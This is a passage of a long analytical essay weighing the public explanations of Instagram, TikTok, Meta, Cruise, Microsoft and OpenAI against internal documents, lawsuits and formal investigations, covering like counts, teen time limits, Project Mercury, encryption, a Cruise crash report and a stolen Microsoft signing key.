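Instagram's other explanation was that its users were divided. It said that hiding likes was "beneficial for some, and annoying to others", so it would let them choose. Fortune (2021) reported that Mosseri had said in April 2021, when Instagram began testing the optional version, that some people wanted like counts to track what was popular. People in the surveys did find popular posts harder to spot, which supports his claim.

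Disagreement among users is a good reason to offer a switch, but it doesn't determine what the default should be. Instagram could have hidden like counts by default and let people turn them back on. According to *Massachusetts v. Meta*, employees had warned that an option people had to turn on was "highly unlikely to be useful". An internal document from August 2021 supported their warning. Fewer than 1% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

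Massachusetts treats these figures as damning, but they also support Instagram's case. If 35% left the counts hidden, the other 65% restored them, even though most people rarely change their settings. A company that only wanted to respect its users' preferences could reasonably have left the counts visible for adults.

Leaving like counts visible by default is harder to defend for teenagers. Mosseri had said that the project was focused on young people, and Instagram could have hidden the counts by default for them alone, presumably losing less revenue. The states whose complaint HackerNoon republished allege that Meta declined to do this. Massachusetts says the counts were still visible by default for young users in October 2023.

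Revenue probably helps explain why. Massachusetts quotes an internal reference to "non-trivial revenue impacts", and blocking the launch over missed revenue targets had been a formal option in 2020. Instagram's two public explanations were largely true, but if revenue was a factor, they left it out. The evidence is weaker than in Apple's case because no message has come out in which Zuckerberg or Mosseri gives a reason for the final decision. The start of the pandemic may also account for some of the delay after March 2020.

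Daisy was an unusually clear test of Mosseri's promise to make decisions that hurt the business. He could fairly reply that the promise applied only to changes that improved well-being, and that the main measure of well-being hadn't changed. In the Journal's interview, he said that Instagram had to be honest about trade-offs and that removing a feature could unintentionally make things worse. Still, many people who heard the promise in 2019 would have expected Instagram to accept a 1% loss so that teenagers would compare themselves with others a little less.

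### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

Unlike Instagram's option, TikTok's 60-minute limit was on by default for teenagers. In the company's tests, it reduced their average use only slightly, from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, according to passages of Kentucky's complaint that Allyn and colleagues read after the failed redaction. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the goal was to add to the number of daily users and keep them on the app. These remarks fit the company's first measure of success, which was public trust gained through media coverage.

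An average can change little even when a few people change a lot. If 3% of teenagers had each cut their viewing by 50 minutes, the average would have fallen by the same minute and a half. TikTok had promised only an "active decision" to continue, so the natural way to judge the limit is to count how many teenagers stopped at the prompt, or to ask them whether they felt more in control. Neither figure appears in the published accounts of the complaint.

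Another internal document that Allyn and colleagues quoted is harder to reconcile with TikTok's public explanation. It stated that minors, unlike young adults, lack the "executive function" to limit their own screen time. Anyone at TikTok who believed this had reason to doubt from the start that a passcode would help. But the author and date are unknown, so the document may not have reached the people who designed the limit.

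TikTok objected that the complaint quoted it out of context. Its spokesman, Alex Haurek, also said the company had voluntarily introduced default time limits, along with parental controls and private accounts for users under 16. This counts in TikTok's favour, though a company hoping to prevent a new law would also act before it had to.

The public still has only the state's quotations from these documents, and even accurate quotations can change as people repeat them. On 11 October 2024, Allyn and colleagues reported the success measure and the project manager's remark as separate items. Two days later, *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) combined them into one employee's statement of the feature's "real goal". The combined version reads like a confession, but the success measure was a line from a list of measures, and the remark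 came from somebody who may not have written that list.

### After the disappointing results

A company that wants good publicity can still do good. A restaurant owner may keep her kitchen clean only to get a good hygiene rating, but her customers are just as safe, because an inspector checks the kitchen. But concern for reputation protects people only when the reputation depends on results. Newspapers report a time limit on the day a company announces it, before anyone outside the company can know whether it works. If TikTok had measured whether parents still trusted it after using the limit for a year, wanting their trust would have given it a reason to make the limit work.

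Concern for reputation may even have favoured the stronger version of Daisy at Instagram. Executives wrote that the press and parents would see a launch as a "strong positive indication that Instagram cares about its users". Wells and colleagues do not date the message and connect it with the optional version of 2021. However, the executives were discussing how to present their findings to Zuckerberg, and the test had hidden likes by default. If they wrote the message in early 2020, they were using publicity to argue for the stronger version, which cost money.

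Mosseri's public statements added to the pressure. According to Massachusetts, employees complained that Meta was in an "awful position" because he had "all but promised" to hide likes. Without those statements, Instagram might not have offered even the option to hide them.

What each company did after learning that the effect was small is the best evidence of what it wanted. Instagram kept studying Daisy for months, and in October 2020 its researchers recommended launching it. Massachusetts alleges that by the end of the year Meta had cut off the team's funding and ranked the project "extremely low on the long list of problems we need to solve". Meta then released an optional version that its own staff expected to make almost no difference. If Meta had simply concluded that likes didn't matter, it could have dropped the idea and said so, but the optional version let Instagram keep part of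 its promise at little cost.

Mosseri deserves some credit for telling reporters that the results had been disappointing. A parent who read his remarks would have expected little from the new setting.

TikTok's conduct looks worse if, as Kentucky alleges, the company did not revisit the issue after its tests. It could have tried a longer pause or a prompt that was harder to dismiss. Instead it publicised the limit, and in October 2024 Haurek was still citing default time limits as one of its "robust safeguards". Failing to act on the test results would be stronger evidence about TikTok's aim than the success measure alone. The measure could have been chosen carelessly, but TikTok had the figure for viewing time and, according to Kentucky, did nothing about it.

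In June 2018, according to *Massachusetts v. Meta*, Instagram executives noted a shortage of "features we can publicly talk about as proof points" of the company's responsibility towards children. That August Meta launched a time-management tool called "Daily Limit", which reminded users when they reached their chosen time but let them continue. In 2021 it added "Take a Break", a prompt that users dismissed 40 times for every time they followed it. Employees thought this indicated a "super low value".

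Fortune (2026) reported that Mosseri objected in court in August 2026 when a lawyer for the states stressed the low usage of a feature that encourages young people to take breaks. The objection has some merit. A reminder is easy to dismiss, so it may be worth having even if only one in 41 leads to a break. But a company that believed this would want as many teenagers as possible to see the reminder. Massachusetts alleges that Meta's researchers found many people didn't know "Take a Break" existed and suggested making it more visible, and that Meta did not do so.

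## Halted research and rejected safeguards at Meta

Meta did not announce that it was leaving "Take a Break" hard to find. Companies publicise the safeguards they add but seldom mention the studies they stop or the restrictions they reject. If such a decision comes out at all, it often does so years later through a lawsuit, and the company first explains it while defending itself in court. The explanation may still be true, but it is easier to believe if someone at the company gave the same reason at the time of the decision.

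Meta's public reasons for three decisions in 2019 and 2020 need to be checked against its internal ones. The company stopped an experiment in which people felt better without Facebook, went ahead with encrypting private messages despite warnings from its own staff, and refused to ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta's researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen on an experiment code-named Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. American school districts suing Meta obtained documents about the experiment in discovery and quoted them in a filing that became public in November 2025. People who stopped using Facebook "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters story on the filing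 carried by Insurance Journal.

The school districts allege that Meta then stopped further work, withheld the result, and concluded internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. Presumably, the reasoning was that people who had read for years that Facebook makes its users unhappy would expect to feel better without it. At least one employee disagreed, writing that the Nielsen study "does show causal impact on social comparison" and adding an unhappy face. Another compared staying silent about the result to tobacco companies keeping quiet when they knew cigarettes were harmful.

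Two versions of the Reuters story describe the first of those messages differently. In what seems to be the earlier one, carried by The Express Tribune, staff assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the findings were valid. The other attributes the remark to "a staffer" and names no recipient. If Clegg received the message, a senior executive knew that the company's own researchers rejected its objection; otherwise, it shows only what one employee thought. The versions also differ over whether participants gave up Instagram as well as Facebook. The narrower account, with one staffer and Facebook alone, is safer to rely on.

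Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study had found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. He said this made "intuitive sense" but showed nothing about the platform's actual effect. According to Fast Company, he suggested that Meta was disappointed by the study's failure to overcome "expectation effects", in which people's beliefs influence what they perceive, rather than by its result.

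Stone's explanation is much the same as the "existing media narrative" objection that Meta's staff were already raising in 2020, so the company did not invent it for the lawsuit. But staff seem to have raised it after seeing the result, even though anyone planning the experiment could have foreseen that participants would know they had quit Facebook. A plan written before the study could settle much of the dispute. If it set out a test for expectation effects and the results failed it, Stone is probably right about why the researchers were disappointed.

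### Testing Meta's objection

In a drug trial, half the patients can take a dummy pill, so that both groups expect the same benefit. There is no dummy version of leaving Facebook. Expectations could therefore have influenced Mercury's results, and they wouldn't have needed to influence many people. Suppose participants rate their mood on a five-point scale, and answers typically vary by about one point from person to person. If one participant in ten gives an answer one point happier simply because she expected to feel better, the average rises by a tenth of a point, or 0.1 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread.)

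The best published experiments found smaller effects than that. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks in autumn 2018. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) describes two much larger experiments from the weeks before the 2020 US election. The researchers paid one group to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and a comparison group to do so for only the first week.

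| Experiment | App | Time away | People | Improvement in well-being (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2020 | Facebook | 4 weeks | 2,743 recruited, about 1,660 compared | 0.09 |
| Published 2025 | Facebook | 6 weeks, against 1 | 19,857 | 0.06 |
| Published 2025 | Instagram | 6 weeks, against 1 | 15,585 | 0.04 |

The measures differ slightly, since the 2020 figure combines several well-being questions, including life satisfaction, and the 2025 figures combine happiness, depression and anxiety. An improvement of 0.09 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, and an improvement of 0.04 to about the 52nd.

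Chance is unlikely to explain the improvements in samples this large, but participants' expectations of feeling better can bias the results as much in a large sample as in a small one. Stone's objection therefore applies to these studies too, and because the effects are so small, a modest bias could account for all of them.

Other results from the same experiments are harder to explain by participants' expectations. In the 2018 study, people who had deactivated Facebook used it about 23% less than the others after the payments stopped. They probably didn't do that just to please the researchers, though they may have done it because they had convinced themselves that they felt better. In the 2020 experiments, the benefit of leaving Facebook came mainly from people over 35, and the benefit of leaving Instagram mainly from women under 25. A general belief that social media is bad for you doesn't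 obviously predict that pattern. However, the researchers called this analysis exploratory, and it needs repeating.

Stone's point about believers could also support the opposite conclusion. If only people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it, their belief might have produced the improvement, or they might have correctly noticed that Facebook was making them miserable. To distinguish between these explanations, Meta could have told some participants to expect an improvement and others to expect none, or tracked something less dependent on self-report, such as how long people slept.

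The objection was a good reason to doubt the size of Mercury's effect and to design a better study, but a weak reason to stop. Stone went too far in treating such experiments as worthless. Instagram had used evidence with the same flaw a few months earlier, when it surveyed users who could see that their like counts had disappeared. Meta also helped run the experiments published in 2025, as part of a joint project with academics on the 2020 election, so it is odd for the company to say that such experiments reveal nothing about its platforms.

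The same project complicates the school districts' account, because it shows that Meta didn't abandon all research of this kind in 2020. But the academics were mainly studying politics, and the agreement gave them the final say over publication. With Mercury, Meta alone could decide whether anyone outside the company saw the result. No message in which the person who made that decision explains it has become public, so expectation effects may have been the actual reason, part of the reason, or an excuse.

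### What Meta told Congress

According to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, the school districts say Meta told Congress that it could not measure whether Facebook and its other apps harmed teenage girls. In their filing, quoted by LegalReader, the districts wrote that "Meta lied to Congress about what it knew."

Whether Meta lied depends partly on who took part in Mercury. The quoted result concerns people who stopped using Facebook and doesn't single out teenage girls. If all the participants were adults, Meta's answer could have been literally true, but it would have been paltering, because a senator who heard it was unlikely to have guessed that the company had run an experiment on its users' mental health and disliked the result. If enough teenage girls took part, the answer was much closer to a factual misstatement.

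Whether Meta was honest in saying it was unable to quantify harm also depends on what its leaders believed about the method. An executive who sincerely thought that Mercury had measured only expectations could say this without lying. He could also have told Congress about the experiment and explained why he distrusted it. Senators could then have asked other researchers whether they agreed.

### Encrypted messages

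Meta kept quiet about Mercury, but it publicized its plans for private messages. In March 2019 Zuckerberg published *A Privacy-Focused Vision for Social Networking*, which argued that people increasingly wanted to talk in private and promised to extend *end-to-end encryption* across the company's messaging services. With this kind of encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company carrying it can no longer scan it for images of child abuse. Facebook had been scanning Messenger for such images and reporting what it found to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes such reports to the police.

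Court filings unsealed in February 2026 showed that people inside Meta had warned that encryption would eliminate a large share of its reports to NCMEC. News outlets gave differing figures for the loss. In October 2019, the US, British and Australian governments wrote an open letter asking Zuckerberg to stop the plan unless the company kept a way for the authorities to read messages. They cited an NCMEC estimate that about 12 million reports a year would disappear. That is about 71% of the 16.8 million reports Facebook made in 2018 and about 65% of the 18.4 million NCMEC received from all sources that year, so outlets could give different percentages for the same estimated loss.

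The warnings show only that Meta knew the change had a serious drawback, though some readers took them as proof that privacy had been a pretext. To show that privacy was a substituted reason, critics would need evidence that Meta wanted something else from the change, such as an executive writing that encryption would spare the company the expense of moderating messages. Without such evidence, the question is whether Meta left the drawback out of its public case.

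In his March 2019 essay, Zuckerberg named child exploitation among the "truly terrible things" that people would use encrypted services for, and conceded that Facebook would find less harm than it could when its systems could read the messages. He did not say that the company might lose most of its abuse reports. Knowing that could well have changed people's opinion of the plan. The omission mattered less after October, when three governments published an estimate of the scale.

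Many reports concern copies of the same images, so the number of lost reports does not equal the number of children whom the police would fail to help. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records testimony from the commander of the state's internet crimes unit that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". But nobody could tell in advance which reports the police would need.

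Meta replied that it could still catch offenders by looking for suspicious patterns of behaviour, limiting adults' contact with teenagers and making it easier for users to report abuse. It did not make encryption the default on Messenger until December 2023, and said it had spent the intervening years building these protections. If the warnings contributed to that delay, Meta took them seriously but still went ahead with encryption.

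Those protections would work less well if Meta's own products were introducing adults to children. In June 2019, three months after Zuckerberg's essay, internal tests found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In October 2020, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of violating connections between adults and minors. These findings mattered to anyone weighing the case for encryption, arguably more than the number of reports did.

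New Mexico cited such documents when it asked a judge to ban encryption on Meta's services for users in the state. Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who had heard months of evidence against Meta, refused in August 2026. He found that recommendations connecting adults with adolescents did the most significant harm, and that the privacy benefits of encryption outweighed the risk to teenagers on WhatsApp, which makes no such recommendations. He also left encryption in place on Facebook, partly because few adolescents in New Mexico use it. He thus accepted that privacy is a good reason for encryption, though his ruling doesn't establish that it was Meta's reason.

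By then Meta had stopped offering end-to-end encryption on Instagram, the app with the most teenagers, and Biedscheid ordered it not to bring the feature back for five years. Meta may have dropped encryption because it learned more about the danger to children, or because a state was asking a court to forbid it, and the decision alone doesn't show which reason counted. Either way, the reversal shows that the promise of private messaging in Zuckerberg's 2019 essay had limits the essay didn't mention.

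### Cosmetic-surgery filters

Instagram lets outside designers make filters that alter a person's face on camera. In October 2019, after criticism of filters that imitated cosmetic surgery, the company removed them while it reconsidered its rules. In its complaint against Meta, Massachusetts described the internal argument that followed. Staff consulted outside experts, who were worried about body image. Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice-president responsible for product design, recommended keeping the ban, and other senior people supported her.

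Zuckerberg refused in April 2020. According to the complaint, he wrote that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen no data suggesting they were harmful. Stewart replied that she would support his decision but did not think it was the right one, given the risks.

These are unusually good records of a company's reasons. The man who made the decision had the power to decide either way, and he wrote down his reasons at the time for a colleague who disagreed with him. Almost no other document about Meta's safety decisions meets all the tests of authorship and timing so clearly.

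Zuckerberg gave much the same account in public six years later, when he testified in Los Angeles in February 2026. He defended the decision as a matter of free expression and said the evidence of harm had not been strong enough to justify a ban. He said Instagram had compromised by allowing other people's filters but not making or recommending any itself.

Zuckerberg's public and private reasons largely matched. In both the email and his testimony, he said that people wanted the filters and that nobody had shown they did harm. In court he emphasized "free expression", which sounds nobler than the "demand" he cited in the email. Demand can mean that people should be free to choose how they look online, or that Instagram will lose users if it removes something they like. The email fits both meanings, and Zuckerberg may not have distinguished them. If the risk of losing users influenced him,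 he didn't mention it in court.

Zuckerberg's remark about data is more open to challenge, because staff had collected expert opinions that the filters were risky. A psychologist's judgement about body image is evidence, but it isn't a measurement of how these filters affect users, so the remark may have been accurate if "data" is read narrowly. Stewart and her colleagues thought the experts' opinions were enough to act on, while Zuckerberg wanted stronger proof before restricting what users could do.

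A company can reasonably require evidence of harm before it accepts a restriction, but then it has to look for that evidence. The Mercury experiment and the filter decision date from the same year, though the experiment had nothing to do with filters and there is no sign that anyone connected the two. Still, if the executives who demand this evidence can also end research that produces unwelcome data, their claim to have seen no evidence of harm is much less reassuring.

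### What the courts decided

Meta's 2026 trials did not settle why the company stopped Mercury or allowed the filters. Juries and judges decided whether Meta had misled people, harmed them or both. One case ended before a jury could decide it.

| Case | How it ended | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | In March a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law. In August a judge found a public nuisance. | $375 million, then $567 million |
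| Los Angeles, one young user | In March a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. | About $6 million, most of it from Meta |
| States' case in Oakland | In August Meta settled during the trial, with no verdict. | Up to $17.1 billion |
| New Mexico, privacy and content | In September a jury found 26 statements wilfully deceptive. | $25 billion, set by a judge in October |

The first New Mexico jury considered whether Meta had accurately described its platforms and their risks to adolescents. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. The jury found 75,000 violations. The judge had told jurors to count one for each person under 18 in the state who used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The jury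 imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. The state had asked for at least $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children*.

Biedscheid then heard the second half of the case without a jury. He found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a mental health crisis among the state's young people, and that Meta had contributed by failing to give the public accurate and accessible information. He rejected the view of Meta's expert witnesses, who had testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. One of the state's experts had relied partly on experiments in which people gave up or cut down on social media, the kind of evidence Stone dismissed.

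His order gave the state less than it wanted. He refused to appoint a monitor or interfere with Meta's algorithms, and he adopted many of Meta's proposals. But he required Instagram and Facebook to hide like counts by default for users under 18, a step Instagram had declined to take in 2021. He also ordered Meta to keep giving outside researchers access to data from its platforms. He let university review boards decide which researchers and projects qualify, so Meta can't end an outsider's study because it dislikes the result.

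In Los Angeles, a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood sued over harm she said the apps had caused her. Jurors had to decide whether the companies had been negligent in designing their apps and had failed to warn users of the dangers. A company can be negligent and still give honest reasons for its decisions, so the verdict has little bearing on whether Meta's explanations were true.

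The August settlement is the largest sum in the table except for a fine that Meta is contesting, but it establishes the least. Reports give different numbers of states because they count different groups. In *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, Deese (2026) counted the states that sued together in federal court in 2023 and whose case was on trial. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) counted everyone the deal covers, which is 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. The $17 billion in some reports is $17.1 billion rounded down, and "up to" means that Meta may pay less.

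When the states announced the deal, Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public" for years (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). This was one side's accusation, and the jury had heard about a week of evidence and reached no verdict. A company may pay $17 billion because it expects to lose, or to avoid the risk of losing more and having its chief executive cross-examined. The sum suggests that Meta's lawyers thought the legal risk was serious, but it isn't proof of any particular claim in the states' complaint, including those about the filters.

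The clearest finding of deception came in September, in a separate New Mexico case that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Jurors considered statements that Zuckerberg, his deputy Sheryl Sandberg and other executives made between 2010 and 2021. According to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*, they found that Meta had "lied willfully" on 26 occasions. The legal finding was of wilful unfair or deceptive practices, which is close to what most people mean by lying. Hendricks (2026) reported in *Potential $219 billion penalty* that the jury sided with the state on 31 of the 34 questions.

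Those 26 statements concerned people's control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of Facebook's rules, and its promise to investigate apps after the scandal. None concerned Mercury, encryption or the filters, so the verdict does not prove that Meta lied about those, though it gives some reason to check the company's account of them more carefully.

The jury multiplied each statement by its expected audience and counted 43,899,720 deceptive violations, or about 20 for every resident of New Mexico. It added five violations for unconscionable practices, so some reports give a total of 43,899,725. At $5,000 each, the fine would have been about $219.5 billion. In October Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

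Mathew found that Facebook kept making promises after its own employees warned that it couldn't keep them, Hendricks reported. For instance, Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified the users of only two apps out of thousands. These warnings are evidence about the company's honesty because employees told it that its statements were untrue and it repeated them. With encryption, by contrast, staff warned of a downside that Zuckerberg had partly admitted. Mathew also quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it".

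Meta calls the case a tax on speech and expects to win on appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). Before the ruling, its lawyer argued that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements. If a higher court agrees, it could reduce or cancel the fine without finding that any of the 26 statements was true.

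## What formal investigations found at Cruise, Microsoft and OpenAI

A jury that finds a company deceived people doesn't have to explain who knew what or why nobody corrected the deception. Investigators are better placed to answer those questions because they can read large numbers of internal records and interview the people who wrote them. Three inquiries that ended between January and March 2024 examined a crash involving a Cruise driverless taxi, a hack of Microsoft's systems and OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

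| | Cruise | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the inquiry | Cruise and its main owner, General Motors | The US Secretary of Homeland Security | A committee of the board that took over after the dismissal |
| Who carried it out | The law firm Quinn Emanuel | The Cyber Safety Review Board | The law firm WilmerHale |
| Access | More than 205,000 documents and 88 interviewees | Briefings and written answers from Microsoft, and interviews with other organisations | More than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews |
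| What the public got | The full report | The full report | A summary of a few paragraphs |
| Conclusion about the official account | Incomplete, but the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators | Inaccurate, and corrected far too late | The old board had stated its reasons accurately |

### Cruise's account of a crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, throwing her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

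The first news reports blamed Cruise alone. The company had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian first, and its managers spent the night trying to correct the coverage. Just after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement for reporters saying that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The team believed this at the time. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, gives an hour-by-hour account of how the company learned that the statement was false.

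At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from the car's data that the car had probably moved again with the woman underneath. He posted this in a chat channel with 77 members. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed. At 6:28 staff received a 45-second video showing it, and at 6:45 the senior leaders met and considered whether to correct the press statement. One interviewee recalled that they decided against it because "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". An employee wrote that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

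Cruise's staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, and showed them a video that ended at the moment of impact. The line was an honest mistake at midnight, but by mid-morning senior members of the communications team knew it was false. On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman, and the company chose not to respond. The head of communications wanted to avoid setting off another round of coverage, and wrote, "We have no obligation to share anything with the press."

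Cruise had a different plan for government officials, which was to show them the full video and answer whatever they asked, on the theory that the video "speaks for itself". The staff who prepared for a call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, expected a question about the dragging. According to notes of their discussion, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick considered it the "biggest issue candidly". But when Wood played the video from his home computer, his internet connection kept failing, and the picture froze or went black. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. NHTSA's officials did not ask about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise brought it up.

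Something similar probably happened an hour later with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed Cruise's cars. DMV officials maintain that the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. Several of Cruise's participants remembered showing the full version, but one disagreed, and a forensic search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. That afternoon, Wood showed the video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials without technical trouble. The officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes.

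The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because the company had not told it about the dragging. Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the next day.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead anyone?

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had been in a position to know about the dragging before the first meeting with officials. But it concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards government. Some of the people who briefed officials said they hadn't known about the dragging. Cruise's chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, said he did not know about it when he left the DMV meeting.

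The lawyers' best argument that Cruise was not trying to hide the dragging from the DMV is that it sent NHTSA the full video within three hours of the call and showed it to city officials the same day. Those agencies might have passed the evidence on to the DMV, and one of them did. The staff who briefed NHTSA had also chosen the full video beforehand because they did not want to be accused of "hiding the ball".

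However, one interviewee had heard that a colleague left the DMV meeting saying something like "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel replied that relief afterwards does not establish an intent to deceive beforehand. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why Cruise stayed silent once staff suspected that the DMV had missed the dragging. The DMV had to ask for a copy of the full video, which it received on 13 October, and nobody at Cruise had called in the meantime to make sure DMV officials understood what had happened. The evidence that staff didn't plan to hide the dragging is much stronger than the evidence that they didn't later choose to keep quiet.

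The finding about intent also covers only Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise's leaders discussed correcting what they had told the press and decided not to, which seems clearly deliberate. Their reasons are unusually well documented. They wanted the public to know that the Nissan had caused the accident, which was true, and they thought a correction would hurt their credibility and prolong the bad coverage.

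Cruise's written reports to NHTSA caused it more legal trouble than the failed video. The rules required Cruise to describe "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging, drafted the first report on 3 October and sent it to Fenrick and two colleagues for approval. One of them, the lawyer Andrew Rubenstein, had told a co-worker after the NHTSA call that the video had cut out before the car moved again. The three approved the report, which left out the dragging. In a second report a week later, Cruise said there were no updates. It disclosed the dragging in its third report, in November, after General Motors had urged it to.

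Chapman (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* that Cruise would pay a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the company also confirmed that it had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four.

In November 2024 Cruise also admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement within three years.

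That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding. When Cruise announced the law firm's report, it said the finding concerned "its oral briefings on October 3", whereas the criminal charge concerned a written report. Prosecutors accepted that technical difficulties had spoiled the video. But Quinn Emanuel had also examined the written reports, and attributed the omissions to lawyers who misunderstood the rules and left the work to a paralegal. The settlement does not establish which explanation is right, and the prosecutors' announcement does not name any employee who intended to obstruct the investigation.

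Cruise accepted all of the law firm's conclusions and said it was "profoundly remorseful" for the woman's injuries and for breaching the public's trust. Its chief executive and leaders of its legal and government-affairs teams left the company.

### Microsoft's stolen key

Cruise took a month to state in a written report to NHTSA that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Microsoft began to doubt one of its public explanations soon after publishing it, but took about six months to correct it.

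In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators have linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. They had a stolen *signing key*, a secret code that Microsoft used to certify that someone had logged in properly. The key let them forge that certification, and a separate flaw let them use it to open almost any account on Microsoft's email service for organisations. The State Department discovered the break-in and told Microsoft.

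In September, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explained how the hackers had probably obtained the key. A system had crashed in April 2021 and mistakenly included the key in a saved snapshot of its memory. Staff had moved the snapshot file to a less secure network, and the hackers had then taken over the account of an engineer who could reach it.

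Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called this route "the most probable mechanism". But it stated as fact that the crash dump had contained the key, when it had never found such a file and had only concluded that one could have existed. The post also said that Microsoft had corrected the faults that let the key into the crash dump and allowed it to go unnoticed.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that Microsoft realised soon after publishing the post that parts of it were inaccurate. The Board, a panel of officials and private experts, was already investigating. Microsoft told the Board about the errors in November but did not tell its customers. The Board kept asking when it would. Microsoft replied once that the errors were "not material", and another time that explaining how it was considering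 an update would reveal privileged legal advice. It published a correction on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the Board's report.

Microsoft could argue that the errors were unimportant. Its correction stressed that its leading theory was still that operational mistakes had let the key leave a secure system, that no more customers were affected, and that customers didn't need to do anything new. Microsoft had also told the Board that it would reassess the post when its investigation was complete. A company that corrects itself after every new finding may confuse people.

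The Board disagreed, and its argument was stronger. A company that doesn't know how an attacker got in can't be sure it has fixed the weakness. Customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause would have underestimated the risk of staying with the company. Waiting for the investigation to end is also a weak excuse, because the original post said the investigation "has concluded".

The September post may have been an honest mistake, but Microsoft chose to leave it uncorrected after November, by which time it had told the Board that the post was wrong. The Board did not establish why. Embarrassment, legal caution or a hope of finding the real answer first would each explain the choice.

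The Board's methods made the reason hard to find. It praised Microsoft's "full cooperation", but its report's account of events inside the company relies mostly on meetings with Microsoft and the company's written replies. The report quotes no emails in which employees argued about the correction. These sources were enough to show that Microsoft's public statements contradicted what it told the Board. To learn who had resisted the correction and why, the Board would have needed messages like those Quinn Emanuel read at Cruise.

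The Board was harsher about the break-in itself, finding that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also got a false statement corrected during the inquiry, which neither law firm reported doing.

### Why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no example. For more than three months afterward, the company said little about the reasons, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

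The next day, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Lightcap was not a director, so his memo is weak evidence of why the directors acted.

Altman returned as chief executive within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. In December a special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale to review what had happened. The committee had reason to want the matter settled, because a finding that Altman had seriously misled the old board would have made it very hard to keep him.

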